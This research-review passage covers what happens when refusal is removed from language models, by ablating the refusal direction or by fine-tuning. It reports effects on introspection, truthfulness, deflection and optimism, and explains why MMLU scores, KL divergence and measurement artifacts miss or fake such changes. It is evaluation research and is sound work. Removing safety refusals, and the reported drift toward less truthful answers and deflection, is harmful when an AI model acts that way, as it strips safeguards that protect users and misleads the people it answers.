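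The clearest side effect that the two methods share is a change in what models report about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* showed that ablating the refusal direction makes models better at noticing concepts inserted into their activations. At one insertion strength, ablation raised the share of insertions that Gemma 3 27B detected from 10.8% to 63.8%. False alarms rose far less, from 0% to 7.3%, so the edited model was not just saying yes to everything. The share of insertions where it both detected and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

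Detection also rose substantially when the researchers fine-tuned models to prefer answers that affirm having thoughts and internal states over answers that deny having them. Because this training targeted those denials rather than refusal in general, the similar rise supports the explanation that safety training had taught the models to deny such states.

The geometry is consistent with this explanation. In Gemma, the main difference between concepts that the model tended to detect and those it tended not to detect was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09). The circuit that detects insertions also remained after the ablation. However, the edit made the model incoherent when the researchers inserted concepts more strongly.

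Kabir and Tiganj found that both methods can also lower truthfulness. Both can leave some refusals in place. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some areas, and the edited models in the share study refused up to 17% of a handful of sensitive prompts. A model that stops refusing outright may still not answer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that ablating one component of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced outright refusals from 65% to 40% on requests that the model normally declines by referring to itself. Most of the lost refusals became deflections, in which the model changes the subject or the framing. Deflections rose from 35% to 50%.

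It is unclear whether ablated and fine-tuned models share the optimism and narrow misalignment. The share study included no fine-tuned models and the OpenAI study included no ablated ones, so neither can separate the effects of losing refusal from the effects of the method used to remove it. Giving both sets of tests to an ablated and a fine-tuned version of the same model would be more informative, especially if the fine-tuning data contained no harmful answers.

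## Why standard tests miss these changes

Researchers who remove a refusal direction usually run the edited model on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and use KL divergence to measure how far its predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. These checks can detect a broken model, but they can easily miss that a working model has become more optimistic or more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. Careless measurement can also produce false positives, because a difference in software can look like a side effect of the edit.

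### What a benchmark score leaves out

A capability benchmark compares answers with a key. If one model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and another says that it is probably Canberra, both are right, and the score doesn't show that one of them hedged. Some dispositions, such as a tendency to bet on rising share prices, have no answer key. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), a study of model compression, distinguishes capability metrics, which measure how well a model performs, from distance metrics, which measure how far it has moved from the original. A model can move far from the original without becoming less capable.

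Accuracy also stays the same when an edit shifts a model's preferences without changing its answers. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. On the MMLU questions that Llama 2 70B answered correctly, the gap averaged 0.76. If an edit moved 0.1 of probability from the right option to the runner-up on every question, each gap would shrink by 0.2, so only answers with a gap below 0.2 would change. Questions about popular misconceptions are more likely to have small gaps, so the same shift could change many of those answers.

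Some benchmarks may also be too easy to reveal damage to reasoning. The reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues edited generally scored lower on three hard tests: the 2025 AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The older chat models that kept their scores had been tested on easier benchmarks, such as GSM8K. But the models also differed, so test difficulty may not explain the contrast.

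### When the answer has to be a letter

Many benchmarks require the model to answer with a letter, with no option to hedge or decline. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, from November 2026, reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B almost always chose a letter, even on questions they had refused in open-ended form. They were right about as often on those questions as on ones they had never refused, so the score measured their knowledge but not whether they would refuse.

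The researchers traced the effect to the requirement to reply with a letter, not to the list of options. In the models' middle layers, a letter choice emerged and the tendency to refuse did not develop. Silencing the attention heads that promote the letters raised Llama's probability of opening with a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while silencing random heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the increase was small and did not occur in Qwen3-8B.

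Removing the refusal direction barely changes which letters Llama chooses, so a multiple-choice test can give the same score whether or not the model can still refuse. The study covered only questions about dangerous knowledge, but a model that answers with just a letter can't express doubt on other subjects either.

Other multiple-choice formats are more sensitive, such as TruthfulQA's, where scores changed after refusal was removed. Results can also depend on the answer labels. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering had an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the original labels and 0.00 with the labels reversed. A direction that seems to control a behaviour may therefore partly control the choice of label.

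### Changes that cancel out

An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relation as

new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N

where N is the number of questions, V the number whose answers change between right and wrong, and f the share of those changes that are improvements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers change, 48 for the better and 52 for the worse. The score falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

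Such cancellation is common in compressed models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a model and a compressed version of it on one task. In 145 comparisons the two had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

A disturbance corrects about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain that models have smaller gaps between their top two options when they are wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. On a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes also has at least a one in three chance of becoming right.

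When steering reduced both capitulation and corrections in Qwen3-4B, the two effects cancelled out and accuracy did not change. Cancellation also affects measures of disposition. After refusal was removed, stated confidence rose in one model and fell slightly in another, so an average over several models could understate both changes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by treating the size and sign of a side effect as separate things to predict.

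### Why a small KL divergence is weak reassurance

KL divergence compares whole probability distributions, so it can detect changes that accuracy misses. If the original model gives the possible answers probabilities pᵢ and the edited model gives them qᵢ, then

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and an edit lowers the probability of the true one from 0.55 to 0.45. The false answer now wins, but the divergence is small:

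0.55 ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02

If the probability of the true answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45 on one question in ten and the other questions don't change, a tenth of the answers go from true to false, but the average KL is only 0.002. Even if every question changed this much, the average would be only 0.02. One edited version of Qwen3.5-27B passed as clean with a KL of 0.034, higher than both of these averages, and its free answers had become less truthful.

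A large divergence, meanwhile, need not change any answers:

| Probability of the true answer | Does the preferred answer change? | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 → 0.49 | Yes | 0.0008 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | Yes | 0.020 |
| 0.95 → 0.75 | No | 0.144 |

The choice of prompts also weakens the check. The KL divergence of 0.034 came from ordinary prompts, so it doesn't measure how the edit affects answers to questions about popular misconceptions. Low KL on harmless requests is good evidence that an edit hasn't disrupted the model's everyday answers, but researchers often use it as evidence about behaviour that those requests don't test.

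*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives a general reason why small KL values hide changed decisions. If an edit shifts the scores of possible next tokens by a small amount ε, the leading token's advantage changes in proportion to ε, but KL grows in proportion to ε². The share of changed decisions therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL, so reducing KL by a factor of 100 reduces changed decisions by a factor of only about 10.

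Felicio measured how often the model's top token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of tokens at which it changed was about κ√KL, with κ between 0.13 and 0.57 depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.034 would correspond to changes at 2% to 10% of tokens. Ablation may not follow the same rule, because removing a direction could push many answers the same way, whereas compression narrowed the top token's lead about as often as it widened it.

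Among lightly changed models, KL may not rank the damage correctly. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B. Across all 28, versions with higher KL tended to have lower benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.72). Among the 17 versions with a KL of at most 0.064, the correlation was 0.00, though KL still closely tracked the number of answers that had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The choice of cutoff explains part of this contrast, because the researchers set it where the correlation with scores stopped being significant.

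*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found no clear correlation between the KL divergence used to select 56 edits and changes in capability (−0.03), but did find one for divergence over longer text (−0.48). The selected edits all had a KL of 0.1 or less, and this narrow range may have hidden a relationship between KL and capability.

Very small KL divergences can also be numerically wrong. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that PyTorch sometimes returns zero or a negative number for two distributions that differ. In 16-bit arithmetic, serious errors begin at around 0.0004. Errors at that scale are too small to explain a reading of 0.034, but they could distort a ranking of nearly identical models.

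### Side effects that come from the measurement

Experimenters can also find side effects that aren't there. In their November study of capitulation, Aamir and Bin Adil repeated a test at three numerical precisions. Moving from 32-bit to either of two 16-bit formats changed 10% to 12% of the labels, which recorded outcomes such as whether the model had kept its answer. Some of these changes would cancel out in an average, but the study's main effect was only 4.8 percentage points. Comparing an original model at one precision with an edited model at another could produce a difference of that size even if the edit had no effect.

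A second problem was that, under the scoring rules, the grader initially counted some deflections as withdrawn answers. Some models responded to the wording of an objection instead of reconsidering the answer. For instance, when told that their friends disagreed, they replied that they had no friends. These deflections made up between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

Counting withdrawals together with flips can reverse a comparison. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, plain doubt caused more flips than emotional appeals. With withdrawals included, emotional appeals seemed to have the larger effect, although that difference could be due to chance. So an edit that only makes a model deflect more often could look like one that makes it less sure of its answers.

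The software that lets researchers intervene on activations caused a third problem by making Llama 3.1 8B fall into repetitive loops. When ordinary software ran the same weights, loops appeared in under 1% of exchanges. Comparing the edited model on the first program with the original on the second would have made the loops look like damage from the ablation. The researchers avoided this by running both models on the same program.

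*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* describes two similar faults in the share study. The pilot compared an original model with an edited one, but different tools had quantised them (stored their weights with fewer bits). Fafuła later retracted the pilot's finding of lost doubt. When faced with the same decision five times, one pilot model reversed its bet in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the unquantised models in the final study.

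Quantisation could plausibly look like a change in hedging. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a model with a 3-bit version of itself on maths problems. The two versions' predictions differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "maybe", some of which researchers might count as hedging.

The other fault in the share study was an outdated chat template, the file that formats a conversation before the model reads it. The edited Gemma came with an older template than the original model did. That template inserted stray brackets and line-break codes into the instructions. Fafuła found this by checking the formatted prompts token by token, then discarded the run and repeated it with the correct template.

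The rule used to extract the final answer from a model's text can greatly change its score. When Singh changed only this rule, a model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If an edit makes a model wordier, that could look like a loss of mathematical ability under a strict extraction rule.

### A better test

A better test would give the original and edited models the same items and compare their results item by item. It would report improvements and losses separately, because large improvements and losses can nearly cancel out. Several answers to one question count as only one independent item, so Aamir and Bin Adil resampled whole questions when they calculated their margins of error. Fafuła resampled whole weeks for the same reason.

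Showing that an edit has no important effect takes more data than failing to find one. Singh recommends declaring in advance the largest difference m that would be acceptable. If d is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong, the number of items needed is about

n = (2.49)² d/m²

This gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence at the usual 5% error rate if the true average difference is zero. In the TruthfulQA experiment with free answers, 135 of Qwen3.5-27B's 790 answers switched from truthful to false or the reverse, so d was 0.17. At that rate, ruling out a difference of two percentage points would take about 2,600 questions, more than three times as many as TruthfulQA contains.

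The models should answer in their own words, because multiple-choice options can suppress the behaviour under study. Grading these answers introduces errors, however. In the capitulation study, the AI grader's judgements matched those of one of the authors on 81% of a sample. Graders should not be told which model wrote an answer, and people should check answers from both the original and edited models, because the edit may change the writing style in ways that affect the grades.

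At least some of the tasks should be ones the original model doesn't refuse, like the share bets, so that a change in the answers can't be just the loss of refusal.

A test also needs a third version of the model, with a random direction removed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares three such controls for steering: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and random vectors that disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. The real vectors increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had effects near zero. The third control is best for testing side effects because it can show, for example, whether removing the refusal direction changes optimism more than removing an equally disruptive random direction.

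Random directions can change a model's behaviour when researchers tune the steering strength. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), adding random vectors had no clear effect on how often the model abstained. But *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions were competitive with purpose-built ones on 6 of 11 tasks when the method fitted the steering strength to the context. If researchers tune the purpose-built direction, they should tune the random one in the same way.

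All versions should run on the same software, with the same precision, chat template and extraction rule. Researchers should also confirm that the formatted prompts are identical. No published study of refusal removal appears to combine all these features. The share study comes close, but it had no random direction, and its main outcome was a choice between two options.

Researchers should set the outcomes and scoring rules before they see any results, and check that those outcomes can vary. In the share study, a small pilot on separate data could have shown that the preset confidence threshold was too low to be useful, and could have been used to settle the list of doubt words before the main results were seen.
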